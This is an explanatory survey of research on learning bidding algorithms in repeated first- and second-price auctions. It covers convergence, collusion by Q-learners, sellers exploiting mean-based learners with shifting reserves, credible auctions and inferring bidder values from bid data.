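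Prices can fall further than this. *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier result that, in a coarse correlated equilibrium of a first-price auction with fixed values, revenue can be as low as 26% of the second-highest value, and the winner's average value can be as low as 81% of the highest. To predict prices, we need to know which algorithms the bidders use.

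### Learning agents in a second-price auction

Kolumbus and Nisan study users who each enter a value into a software agent, which bids for them in a long series of auctions. The values never change, and no agent bids above the value its user entered. Most of their agents use multiplicative weights, which, like WIN-EXP, picks bids at random but is more likely to pick those that would have earned more.

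In one simulation of five million second-price auctions, the first user enters 1 and the second enters 0.5. If bids were truthful, the first user would win every time and pay 0.5. She wins nearly every time in the simulation, but pays only about 0.27 on average.

At first, both agents bid more or less at random. The first agent soon finds that bids above 0.5 always win, and it stops making lower ones. All bids above 0.5 win at the same price, so their weights stay equal and it keeps choosing among them at random. The second agent now earns zero whatever it bids, so its weights stop changing and it keeps bidding anywhere between 0 and 0.5. If those bids were spread evenly, the average price would be 0.25. The actual average is slightly higher because the second agent won a few auctions at the start, mostly with its higher bids, and the weights on those bids rose.

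Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in general for two multiplicative-weights agents with different values. The agent with the higher value always wins in the long run, and the average price stays strictly below the second-highest value. In simulations, they find the same effect with another standard learning method and in auctions that sell several advertising slots at once.

A user can exploit this by giving her own agent a false value. Suppose her value is 0.4 and her rival has entered 0.5. If she enters 0.4, she always loses. If she enters 1, her agent wins at an average price of 0.27, and she makes about 0.13 per auction. A higher report also lowers the price, because fewer of her agent's early bids fall below 0.5. Her rival's agent then wins fewer auctions at the start, so it shifts less towards its higher bids.

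This is consistent with the dominant-strategy theorem, which holds the rival's bid fixed. Here, the value a user reports changes what the rival's agent learns and therefore how it bids later. Lying can also lose her money, because the price is roughly half of what the losing user reports. If her rival had entered 0.9, she would pay about 0.45 for items worth 0.4 to her.

### The same agents at first price

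In a first-price auction, agents with values of 1 and 0.5 end up bidding close to 0.5. The agent with the higher value wins almost every time and pays about 0.5, the same price it would pay in a second-price auction if both bid truthfully.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent pays its own bid, so it has a reason to lower it. If it lowers its bid to 0.3, the other agent learns that bids between 0.3 and 0.5 are profitable and raises its own. The winner then has to bid higher to keep winning. This stops only when the price is near 0.5, where the losing agent has nothing left to gain. In a second-price auction, the winner never lowers its bid, so the loser never learns that a higher bid might have won.

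Kolumbus and Nisan prove a conditional version of this for two mean-based learners. Mean-based learners, such as multiplicative weights, are algorithms that rarely play a bid whose average past payoff is clearly worse than another's. If the joint pattern of bids converges, the user with the higher value wins with probability approaching 1, and the price is within a few bid increments of the second-highest value.

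The proof considers the lowest bid that each agent still makes. If these two bids are equal and well below the second-highest value, either agent would do better by bidding one increment more, which turns a tie into a win. If they differ, the lower one never wins, and the agent making it could earn more with another bid. This argument rules out the pattern with four pairs of bids. In that pattern, a fixed bid of 0 earns 0.125 on average and a fixed bid of 0.47 earns 0.265, so a mean-based agent would stop bidding 0.

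### Honest with the auction or with the agent

A user is truthful to her agent if she enters her real value, whether or not the agent then bids that value in the auction. The table shows what the user with a value of 0.4 earns against a rival who reports 0.5.

| Her report | Second price | First price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Loses, earns 0 | Loses, earns 0 |
| 1 | Wins at about 0.27, earns 0.13 | Wins at about 0.5, loses 0.10 |

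In a first-price auction, the agents shade their bids, so a user's report decides only whether she wins, and her rival's report sets the price. The users therefore face the same incentives as bidders in a second-price auction, and honest reporting is best, apart from a small loss that vanishes over time. In a second-price auction, the agents could safely bid truthfully, but the losing agent doesn't learn to do so, and the users no longer face second-price incentives.

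A learning agent is therefore a better proxy than one with a fixed shading rule, which a user could profitably deceive whenever its estimate of F was wrong. But an advertiser should be careful about relying on this result, because it covers only two profit-maximising agents bidding for one item and assumes that their bids converge.

Once there are two advertising slots, it is no longer an equilibrium for users to report their true values to the agents that bid for them. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a first-price auction in which the top slot gets twice as many clicks as the bottom one and both users value a click at 1. If both report honestly, the seller receives 31% of the total value. In the equilibrium they find, one user reports as high a value as possible, the other reports about 0.54, and the seller receives 11%. Each user would rather be the one who exaggerates, but they both lose money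 if both do. The calculation relies on a formula for the agents' bids that fits the simulations well but has not been proved.

### Teaching the losing agent at second price

A seller can also repair the second-price auction. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) first shows that the problem depends on how fast the two agents learn. The losing agent gets useful evidence only while the winner still makes some bids below the loser's value. The loser settles on bidding its true value before that evidence runs out if it learns much faster than the winner, but not if they learn at similar speeds. The same is true of most truthful auctions that don't use chance to pick the winner.

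One proposed fix is to add a little randomness, so that bidding truthfully is strictly better than any other bid, even for an agent that usually loses. For example, suppose that in 1% of auctions the seller picks one bidder at random, draws a price uniformly between 0 and 1, and sells the item at that price if that bidder offered at least that much. When an agent with a value of 0.5 is picked, it earns 0.125 on average if it bids 0.5, but only 0.105 if it bids 0.3 or 0.7. The losing agent now has a reason to bid its true value, whatever the winner bids.

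Aggarwal and colleagues prove that all mean-based learners then converge to truthful bidding, and that users gain almost nothing by misreporting to their agents. The random part can be so small that the auction is nearly the same as the original. With learning bidders, such an auction can raise more revenue than any second-price auction with a reserve price. It couldn't do so if bidders were fully rational and their values were drawn from one well-behaved distribution.

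The seller still loses revenue while the agents learn. More randomness speeds up the learning but sells more items to the wrong bidder. If the seller uses the same auction throughout, the loss over T auctions, compared with truthful second-price bidding, grows at least as fast as T^(3/4) in the worst case. If the seller starts with a randomised auction and switches once to second price, the loss is about √T. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million auctions is about 31,600 with a single auction design and 1,000 with the switch. These results assume that values are fixed and that each agent learns what every possible bid would have earned.

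### When first-price bids converge

The first-price result of Kolumbus and Nisan begins with "if the bids converge", and several other papers ask when they do.

Feng and colleagues prove convergence for mean-based learners whose values are redrawn in every auction, provided that all bidders start with a long phase of random bidding. In second-price auctions, any number of bidders then learn to bid their values. Kolumbus and Nisan found otherwise, partly because without redrawn values the same bidder loses every time. In first-price auctions, the proof covers only two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, who learn to bid half their values, as in the textbook equilibrium.

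The random phase in these proofs is very long. For two bidders with evenly spread values and ten possible bids, the second-price result guarantees nothing until the phase exceeds about 1.8 million auctions. In experiments, Feng and colleagues saw much faster convergence.

In *Nash Convergence of Mean-Based Learning Algorithms in First Price Auctions*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2021) drop the random phase but keep the values fixed. They find that the outcome depends on how many bidders share the highest value. Suppose that value is 10, at least two bidders have it, and bids are whole numbers. These bidders first learn that bidding 1 earns more than bidding 0. Once nobody bids 0, bidding 2 earns more than bidding 1, and so on up to 8.

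At that point the number of bidders matters. If three of them bid 8, each wins a third of the time and earns 2/3 on average, while a bid of 9 would win every time and earn 1, so they all move to 9. If only two bid 8, each earns 1 on average, the same as a bid of 9 would earn. They may stay at 8 or move to 9, and Deng and colleagues found that the same algorithm can end up at different bids in different runs.

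When only one bidder has the highest value, the bids may never settle on an equilibrium. In one example, the values are 10, 7 and 7. The top bidder always bids 7, and the other two cycle through bids of 6 and 1, 1 and 6, and 1 and 1. The top bidder could have won a third of the auctions by bidding 2. The losers earn zero whatever they bid, so they have no reason to bid more steadily. This doesn't hurt the seller here, who still receives 7 every time.

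For the seller, it may be enough that revenue converges, even if the bids don't. Ahunbay and colleagues prove this for online gradient ascent. A bidder using this method assigns a probability to each possible bid and, after each auction, shifts probability towards the bids with higher expected payoffs. If the two bidders with the highest values both do this with suitable step sizes, then in the long run average revenue is at least the second-highest value minus two bid increments, and the winner's average value is within two increments of the highest. The other bidders may behave in any way as long as they bid less than their values.

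This result removes the condition on how many bidders share the highest value. It needed a new kind of proof because gradient ascent isn't mean-based and, in some other games, keeps choosing options that do worse than another option no matter what the opponents do.

*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) gets a similar revenue result under the stronger assumption that bidders have low swap regret. Swap regret is how much more a bidder would have earned by replacing one bid with another every time she made it, for example by bidding 0.01 whenever she bid 0. In the pattern with four pairs of bids, that change would have raised her payoff in those auctions from 0.5 to 0.99. Her swap regret is therefore large even though her ordinary regret is negative, so bidders with low swap regret can't sustain this pattern.

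Ipsen and Skoulakis also bound how long this takes. If bids are multiples of 1/k between 0 and 1, the standard method needs at most about k⁵/ε² auctions to bring the seller's average revenue within about 3/k + ε of the second-highest value. For bids in cents and ε = 0.01, that is 100 trillion auctions, leaving out constants. If two bidders both use a more specialised algorithm, the bound falls to about two million. Simulated bidders using the standard method converged faster than its bound suggests, but a seller still can't use convergence in the limit to predict next month's revenue.

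### Learners that keep first-price bids low

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found the opposite with Q-learning, a widely used method of learning by trial and error. In their simulations, two bidders each valued the item at 1 and chose from 19 bids between 0.05 and 0.95. They ran 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each. In second-price auctions, both bidders ended up bidding 0.95 in every experiment. In first-price auctions, average revenue was 0.24.

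Each algorithm stores an estimate of the long-run payoff of every bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. After each auction, it updates only the estimate for the bid it made.

Suppose both bidders have been bidding 0.30, so each earns 0.35 on average. One of them tries 0.35, wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries various bids and eventually moves to 0.35 as well. Now each earns only 0.325. Their stored estimates for 0.30 date from when both were bidding it, so 0.30 looks better than 0.35, and they drift back to it. The bids keep cycling this way and never rise far.

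Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several explanations for the difference between the two formats. The lack of a dominant strategy in first-price auctions is not the main reason, because auctions that charge nearly the second price also lack one, and bidders still competed in them. First-price auctions also have fewer profitable higher bids, but this isn't the main reason either, since results changed little when bidders could experiment only with neighbouring bids. When the simulations started with both bidders at 0.40, second-price bids still rose to the competitive level, while first-price bids stayed low.

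The best-supported explanation is that a first-price winner wants to win by as little as possible, so after one bidder raises her bid, the two bids are likely to meet again at a low price. Kolumbus and Nisan's agents face the same incentive, but in their case it helps raise the price to the second-highest value, because those agents update every bid after every auction.

Banchio and Skrzypacz confirmed this by telling their bidders the minimum bid to win, as Google does. The algorithms could then update their estimates for every possible bid after each auction. Once the rival has moved to 0.35, the report shows that 0.30 would lose, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for 0.30 and doesn't return to that bid. First-price bids rose to about 0.90, close to the competitive level. This gives sellers a reason to publish minimum-bid reports, although the reports help only if bidding software uses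 them to update its estimates for bids it didn't make.

The low prices are not a coarse correlated equilibrium, so they don't conflict with the convergence theorems. If both bidders stay at 0.25, each earns 0.375 per auction, while a fixed bid of 0.30 against the same rival would have earned 0.70, so each has a regret of at least 0.325 per auction. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing behave as if they had low regret, which counts against such outcomes there, although search engines use a form of second-price auction. The evidence wouldn't rule out a pattern like the four pairs of bids, which has no regret.

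In the simulations, adding a third Q-learning bidder made low prices harder to sustain, but low prices returned when the algorithms gave more weight to future payoffs.

It is unclear how far the result applies to real markets. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) points out that it comes entirely from experiments with Q-learning, while the main bidding systems on large platforms pace budgets, which is a different problem. Even among Q-learners, the outcome depends on the setting. Feng and colleagues tested a neural-network version of Q-learning in auctions where values change from one to the next, and it converged much as their mean-based learners did.

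Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, give a more general account of which algorithms can collude. They study sellers who compete on price, so collusion means high prices rather than low bids. They prove that two learners will reach competitive prices if each stops choosing options that have almost always done worse than some other option. Mean-based learners and learners with low swap regret both meet this condition. As in auctions, low ordinary regret isn't enough to guarantee a competitive outcome.

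In earlier experiments by other researchers, Q-learning sellers captured about 70% of the extra profit available from collusion. Nisan and Zerah attribute this to the weight those algorithms gave future profits. A seller's algorithm can learn not to cut its price today because doing so leads to a price war tomorrow. That can't be the main explanation for the results of Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. Their bidders kept no record of earlier bids, and once they could update every estimate, they competed despite giving future profits the same weight as before.

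Nisan and Zerah's theorem also doesn't apply directly to first-price auctions. It rules out only options that are strictly worse than another option whatever the rival does. Against a rival's bid of 0.50, bids of 0.10 and 0.20 both earn zero, so neither is strictly worse than the other. The auction proofs have to compare average payoffs instead.

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidding algorithms that keep a record of their rivals' past bids might learn to take turns winning at low prices, because each could use the minimum-bid report to detect when the other had broken the pattern. Publishing the report could then lower the seller's revenue instead of raising it.

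## Bidding when the seller adapts to past bids

The seller sees every bid and, like rival bidders, learns from past ones, which can be used to set terms for the next sale. Vickrey's proof covers a single auction, so it doesn't apply when a bidder's current bid affects the price she faces in a later one.

### How a truthful bid can raise tomorrow's price

Suppose Ann values an item at 10 on each of two days, and the seller runs a second-price auction both times. The competing bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The first auction has no reserve price. For the second, the seller assumes that Ann's first bid was her value and makes it the reserve, so if she wins she pays the reserve or the competing bid, whichever is higher. Nothing follows the second auction, so she bids 10 in it. Her average profits depend on her first bid:

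| First bid | Profit on day one | Profit on day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 4.80 | 1.80 | 6.60 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 4.80 | 6.60 |

A bid of 10 is still the best one for day one taken alone. But it costs her the whole of day two, and a bid of 5 earns her half as much again in total. (A seller who knew that Ann was halving her value would double her bid and set the reserve at 10.)

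First-price auctions have a similar problem. Ann's best bid in a single first-price auction here is 5, and a reserve of 5 on day two would not hurt her. But a seller who infers her value by doubling her first bid would set the reserve at 10. She would then make no profit on day two, and her total profit would be 2.5. If she expects this, she should bid 3 on day one, which raises her total profit to 4.5.

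Ann can again safely bid her true value in a second-price auction if she is a price-taker, meaning that her bid today doesn't affect later prices. A seller can arrange this by computing Ann's reserve price only from other people's bids. The datacentre market in *Bring Your Own Objective* hides information instead. Its bidding programs see only a network-wide summary of past prices, and they pay in one sum when their task is finished. This makes the effect of a single bid hard to exploit but doesn't remove it.

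Some markets come close to price-taking without such a design. Nedelec and colleagues contrast eBay, where most buyers take part in only a few auctions, with advertising exchanges, where the same few firms buy from the same seller billions of times a day. An eBay buyer has little reason to care what the site learns from her bid.

### Reserves computed from a long record of bids

A seller with a long record of past bids can do better than copying one bid. If a buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a take-it-or-leave-it price of p sells with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. The price that maximizes these average earnings, called the monopoly price, is 0.5.

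In 1981, Roger Myerson worked out the highest expected revenue a seller can earn from a truthful auction in which no bidder loses by taking part. Myerson's optimum assumes that bidders' values are independent and that the seller knows the distribution of each one. With one bidder, the seller reaches the optimum by charging the monopoly price. With several bidders who share the same well-behaved distribution, a second-price auction with the monopoly price as its reserve reaches it. For two bidders with uniform values, the optimum is 0.417 per auction, compared with 0.333 without a reserve. If the distributions differ, the seller ranks bidders by the score v − (1 − H(v))/h(v) and keeps the item if every score is negative. Here v is the bidder's value, H(v) is the chance that the value is at most v, and h is its density.

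In practice the seller doesn't see bidders' values, so he sets reserve prices from their past bids. Abeille, Calauzenes and colleagues (2018) prove in *Explicit shading strategies for repeated truthful auctions* that a bidder should then shade her bids even in second-price auctions. If she lowers all her bids by 1%, the monopoly price the seller computes from them and uses as her reserve also falls by 1%. She clears the reserve for the same items and pays less whenever the reserve sets her price. She also loses some auctions to rivals, but only ones she would have won at almost no profit.

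With one truthful rival and uniform values, a truthful bidder earns 0.083 per auction. If she bids 70% of her value, her reserve falls from 0.5 to 0.35 and she earns 0.102.

Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019), in *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, find a better rule, which raises some bids instead of lowering them. In this example, she bids truthfully when her value is above 0.5 and bids 0.25/(1 − v) when it is below. For a worthless item she bids 0.25, and for an item worth 0.4 she bids 0.417. At any reserve p between 0.25 and 0.5, the seller sells to her with probability 0.25/p, and so expects to earn 0.25 from her. If the seller picks 0.25, she always clears the reserve. She loses a little on low-value items but pays less for high-value ones, and her average profit rises to 0.132. Nedelec and colleagues also trained a small neural network, which reached 0.141, about 70%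 more than truthful bidding.

The rule works only if an indifferent seller picks the low reserve, though the bidder could make the seller prefer it by changing her bids slightly. The gain also shrinks as more bidders compete, because rivals' bids then set the price more often than the reserve does. With exponentially distributed values, it falls from 50% with two bidders to 14% with four. Nedelec and colleagues cite a median of six participants in online advertising auctions, so the typical gain is probably modest.

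If all the bidders respond like this, the seller's data may be worth nothing to it. Abeille and colleagues find an equilibrium for bidders with the same distribution facing Myerson's auction. With two bidders and uniform values, each bids (1 + v)/4, so the bids run from 0.25 to 0.5. The seller's calculation then gives a reserve of 0.25, which excludes nobody, and revenue falls back from 0.417 to 0.333. The paper recommends simple first-price auctions, with no reserve or with one that is fixed and the same for everyone. (All five authors had positions at Criteo, a company that buys advertising space.)

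### Whether the bidder can check the price

A seller can also cheat within a single auction. Suppose Ann bids $100 in a second-price auction and the second-highest bid is $60. The seller tells her the second-highest bid was $99 and charges her $99. Ann never sees the other bids, so she can't tell that the seller lied. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls a deviation safe if everything each bidder observes could also have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if the seller never gains from a safe deviation. The paper quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging an elderly man who bid by mail his full bid on every lot.

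If the seller always raises the price to the winner's bid, the auction is in effect a first-price auction, and truthful bidding earns nothing. Suppose Ann values the item at v, thinks the seller will raise the price to her bid with probability q, and faces a competing bid drawn uniformly from a range starting at zero. Her best bid is then v/(1 + q), which is her full value if she trusts the seller completely, two-thirds of it if she expects cheating half the time, and half of it if she expects cheating every time.

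In a first-price auction, the winner can check the price she is charged against her own bid. Akbarpour and Li study auctions that achieve Myerson's optimal revenue and charge only the winner, when bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. Of these, the only credible sealed-bid auction is the first-price auction with a reserve, where credible means that the seller can't profit by breaking the rules in ways bidders wouldn't detect. An ascending auction is also credible, because a seller who invents bids risks driving out the real bidder, and truthful bidding is safe in it. But it takes several rounds of messages, and an ad exchange has only milliseconds.

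The credibility proof assumes that everybody knows the right reserve. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows what can happen when the right reserve depends on the seller's private costs. Li therefore goes too far in saying that auctioneers no longer have secret ways to boost the price (*Auction Theory Ph.D.s Share Five Things…*, a trade-press interview in AdExchanger).

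In their example, each of two bidders values the item at 1 or 2 with equal chance. A seller with no costs should set a reserve of 1, and a bidder with a value of 2 then bids 5/3. A seller with costs of 0.7 should set a reserve of 2. But if a seller with no costs receives a bid of 5/3 from the first bidder, it can tell the second that the reserve is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the first still pays 5/3. The seller then averages 1.83 instead of 1.67, and neither bidder sees anything odd. Bidders who expect this will bid less from the start, so the seller earns less than if it could commit to a reserve. Banchio and colleagues show that the seller can solve the problem by announcing the reserve publicly before anyone bids.

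The seller might also go back to the winner and ask for more. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a winner who bid 7 for an item worth 10 would still gain by paying 8. The first-price rule therefore keeps her payment at 7 only if she can commit to refusing.

### How a seller can exploit a learning program

Sellers can also exploit bidding software. Mean-based learning algorithms, such as multiplicative weights, choose bids based on their average past payoffs, so if a bid paid well for a long time, they keep favoring it long after it stops paying. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller who knows this can take nearly all of the bidder's surplus.

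The first example has one bidder, whose value is 0.25 in half the auctions, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter. She sees her value before each auction and learns separately how to bid at each value. Her average value is 0.5, and Myerson's optimal revenue is 0.25 per auction, so an ordinary seller would earn 150 over 600 auctions.

The exploiting seller accepts bids of 0, which never win, and 1, which always win. It charges the winner nothing in the first 300 auctions and 1 in the last 300. In the table, the running total for each value is what a bid of 1 would have earned so far if the bidder had had that value in every auction.

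| Value | Running total after 300 auctions | Change per auction after that | When she stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75 | −0.75 | After auction 400 |
| 0.5 | 150 | −0.50 | After auction 600 |
| 1 | 300 | 0 | Never |

From auction 301 to 400 she always buys at a price of 1, and in the last 200 auctions she buys half the time. The seller earns 200 instead of 150. When her value is 0.5, she pays twice what the item is worth to her throughout the second half, because the early profits keep the total for that bid above zero.

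To take nearly everything, the seller adds more bids and staggers their terms:

1. At the start, only the highest bid wins, and it wins for free. The learner finds it profitable and keeps making it.
2. The seller starts charging 1 for that bid. The learner goes on making it for as long as its running total is ahead.
3. The next bid down begins to win for free. Its total builds up and overtakes the first, so the learner switches to it.
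4. The seller starts charging 1 for that bid as well, then repeats the cycle with the next one, using shorter and shorter free spells.

A learner with a higher value builds up a larger total, so she keeps paying for longer. With the right timing, a bidder whose value is v gets the item nearly every time and pays a price of 1 in a fraction v of those auctions, so her average price is about v. The seller doesn't need to know how her values are distributed. Her regret stays low throughout, because no single fixed bid would have earned her much either.

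*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based bidders whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution.

But this scheme is not a first-price auction. It gives a bidder good reason to bid above her value, since a high bid may win for free. In a first-price auction, such a bid can only lose money. If she never bids above her value, the seller can't take everything, but it can still earn more than Myerson's optimum by running a first-price auction and lowering the reserve over time.

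Take the same bidder and let her bid 0.25 or 0.5. The reserve is 0.5 for the first 200 auctions and 0.25 for the other 400. When her value is 1, a bid of 0.5 earns 0.5 each time from the start. A bid of 0.25 earns 0.75 each time, but only from auction 201, and its total doesn't catch up until auction 600. She therefore keeps paying 0.5 for items she could have had for 0.25. At a value of 0.5 she has made no profit from the higher bid, so she switches as soon as the reserve falls. The seller earns 175 in all, compared with 150 from the best fixed reserve. (It would set its prices a hair lower to break ties.)

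Braverman and colleagues prove that, for some distributions, falling reserves can earn any multiple of Myerson's optimum, although that may still be a tiny share of the bidder's total value. They don't document a seller who does this, and mention only anecdotal evidence that search engines change reserves over time in auctions with a single bidder. They also note that search engines rarely publish how they set reserves. The risk is still broad because most learning programs for first-price auctions are mean-based. In *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024) classify the methods of Han and colleagues, Balseiro and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues as mean-based.

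### Learning rules that limit the seller's gain

In the free-item example, the bidder would have done better at a value of 0.5 if she had stopped buying after auction 400, as she did at 0.25. Braverman and colleagues base a defence on this. For each value, the program can either choose a bid or act as it would at some lower value, and it learns which works best. If the bidder could never have done better by acting as though her value were lower, her purchases and payments look much like those of a bidder in a truthful auction, and the seller can't average more than Myerson's optimum. But Kumar and colleagues calculate that the method's regret grows like T^(7/8) when values can be anything between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, that is about 178,000 over a million auctions, compared with 1,000 for a method with regret of order √T.

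In their own method, the program instead learns how often to make each bid. If higher values get higher bids, these frequencies determine the bidding rule. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and a bidder bids 0 below a value of 0.3, 0.25 from there to 0.8, and 0.5 above that. Her list of frequencies is 30%, 50% and 20%. Kumar and colleagues call this learning over distributions of bids. The list is also called a quantile strategy, because it divides her values into the lowest 30%, the next 50% and the top 20%. As a function of the list, her average profit has no separate peaks with dips between them, so a program can find the best list by making small changes that raise her average profit.

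Suppose the competing bid is 0.2. Bidding 0.25 instead of 0 at values just below 0.3 would have gained her 0.05, and bidding 0.25 instead of 0.5 at values just above 0.8 would have saved her 0.25. With a step size of 0.01, the program lowers the first threshold from 0.3 to 0.2995 and raises the second from 0.8 to 0.8025. This is gradient ascent, and it has to be the "agile" version, which sets a share to zero if a step would push it below zero and discards the excess. A "lazy" version carries the excess forward, so later steps must offset it before the share can rise above zero. This makes the lazy version mean-based, and a seller can exploit it with falling reserves.

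The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues is that a seller earns at most Myerson's optimum × T, plus an amount of order √T, from a bidder who uses this method in T first-price auctions, however it changes the reserve. The conditions are:

- She sees her value before bidding, and her values are independent draws from one distribution with a bounded density.
- The allowed bids form a finite, evenly spaced list.
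- After every auction, she learns the larger of the competing bid and the reserve.

Her regret is also of order √T, even against arbitrary competing bids. If competition is stable and she knows the distribution of her own values, it falls to order log T. This doesn't contradict the earlier √T lower bound, because that bound uses a bidder whose value never changes, and a bounded density rules out such a bidder. A second version of the method treats her values as uniform, so she doesn't need to know their distribution. If all the bidders use it, the seller's total revenue has the same kind of cap. An advertiser also gains at most order √T by giving this version false values.

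Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, shows that any low-regret algorithm can replace gradient ascent if the bidder runs it on the list of shares and feeds it the gradient, meaning how much her profit would have changed with a small increase in each share. For example, multiplicative weights is exploitable when run directly on bids but safe when run on shares in this way.

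Zhao's guarantee limits the seller's average revenue per auction to Myerson's optimum plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of auctions grows. The seller may change the auction format every time, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing. But the conditions on the bidders are stricter. They must all use the method, their values must be independent draws from continuous distributions, and after each auction they must learn all the bids and the format. The allowed bids are again finite in number and evenly spaced. With n bidders, K possible bids and multiplicative weights, total revenue over T auctions exceeds Myerson's optimum × T by at most order n√(T log K). For two bidders, a hundred possible bids and a million auctions, that is about 4,300, ignoring constants.

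The proof compares each real auction with an imaginary truthful one. Zhao constructs the imaginary auctions so that, over the whole series, the real revenue exceeds the imaginary revenue by at most the bidders' total regret, which their algorithms keep small. No truthful auction can earn more than Myerson's optimum on average, so the real auctions can't earn much more than that.

Both guarantees still leave the seller free to use the best fixed reserve, and neither covers bidders with budgets.

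### What a repeated bidder should check

In second-price auctions, the bidder should find out whether her bids affect the reserve prices she faces. She can lower her bids by 30% on a random selection of websites for a few weeks and see whether reserves fall more there than on the other sites. If they do, bidding her full value is costing her money, and she should bid further below it the fewer rivals she has.

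She can test for invented bids by switching at random between bids of 8 and 10 for similar items. In an honest auction, she should win about equally often at prices below 8 with either bid, since her bid doesn't affect what she pays. If the higher bid wins noticeably less often at those prices, the seller is probably raising the price towards her bid, and she should bid as she would in a first-price auction. The test won't work if the seller changes its reserves in response, so she should keep the test short.

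In a first-price auction, she should compare each bill with her bid and refuse to pay more than she bid. She should also ask the seller to announce the reserve to everyone before the auction. AdExchanger reports that the standard format for bid requests has a field for the reserve, but that it wasn't clear how often sellers used it.

She should also check her own software. She can compute the best bid for a given value twice, once from last week's competing bids and reserves and once from the whole record. If the bid computed from last week's data is much lower and the program still bids the higher amount, she is overpaying, like the bidder who kept paying 0.5 after the reserve fell to 0.25. Discarding old data is a quick fix, but it makes her estimates less accurate when the market is stable. If she receives minimum-bid reports that include the reserve, she can instead use the method of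 Kumar and colleagues, which adapts to a falling reserve while keeping regret low.

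## Checking from bid data whether bidders shade enough

An advertiser knows what an impression is worth to her, so she can check her own shading. A researcher or seller sees only her bids and has to infer her value from them.

In a second-price auction, a bidder bids her value if she wants profit, has no budget to protect and doesn't expect her bids to affect later prices, so a bid of 0.6 means a value of 0.6. In a first-price auction, the same bid can come from very different values. In the textbook equilibrium with uniform values, a bidder who bids 0.3 has a value of 0.6 if she faces one rival, but only 0.33 if she faces nine.

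### From a bid back to a value

The first-order condition for the best bid, b = v − F(b)/f(b), can be turned round:

v = b + F(b)/f(b).

Every term on the right side of the equation comes from bid data. If m is uniform on [0, 1], then F(b) = b and f(b) = 1, so v = 2b, and a bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.6.

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, turned this into a general method that uses all the bids from many auctions. They assume that bidders draw independent values from one distribution and bid their equilibrium strategies. If there are n bidders and each one's bids have distribution H and density h, then F(b)/f(b) equals H(b)/((n − 1) × h(b)). The analyst estimates H and h, converts every bid into an implied value, and then estimates the distribution of those values. Guerre and colleagues prove that this works without any assumption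 about the shape of that distribution.

The method can't detect poor shading by itself, because it assumes that every bid is a best reply and computes the value that would make it one. If a bidder with a value of 0.6 forgets to shade and bids 0.6 against a uniform m, the formula estimates her value as 1.2. Nothing in the first-price data contradicts this estimate. The analyst needs a separate measure of the bidder's value to catch the mistake.

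### A lower bound that assumes less

The density f is hard to estimate, since it depends on how many competing bids fall in a very narrow range. Alcobendas and Zeithammer (2023), in *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions*, avoid it by assuming only that a bidder prefers her bid b to any lower bid b′. In symbols, F(b) × (v − b) is at least F(b′) × (v − b′), which rearranges to

v ≥ b + (b − b′) × F(b′) / (F(b) − F(b′)).

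Suppose a bidder bids 0.6 in 1,000 auctions. The highest competing bid is at most 0.5 in 500 of them and between 0.5 and 0.6 in another 100. By bidding 0.6 instead of 0.5, she wins 100 more items at 0.6 each, but she also pays 0.1 more for each of the 500 items she would have won anyway. The extra items therefore cost her 60 plus 50, or 1.1 each, so bidding 0.6 is better than bidding 0.5 only if she values an item at 1.1 or more. If she bid 0.6 for the same items a month ago under second-price rules, when her best bid was her value, she isn't shading enough.

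A uniform m would produce these counts on average, and the bound is then b + b′. As b′ approaches 0.6, the bound rises towards 1.2, the value from the exact formula. For a bidder who bids 0.3, comparing that bid with 0.2 gives a value of at least 0.5, which is consistent with her true value of 0.6.

The bound can be used to detect too little shading, but not too much. For example, a bidder with a value of 0.6 who bids only 0.1 gives up nearly half her possible profit. She still passes the test because the lower bound on her value implied by her bid is at most 0.2, which is below her actual value.

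### Eleven advertisements before and after a switch

Alcobendas and Zeithammer applied the bound to an unnamed advertising platform that moved all its auctions to first price at once in early 2019. They followed 11 creatives (individual advertisements) from a month before the switch to three months after. Four large demand-side platforms made 19 million bids to show these ads in the same position on one publisher's website. Alcobendas and Zeithammer used each creative's average bid in the last month of second-price auctions as the separate measure of its value.

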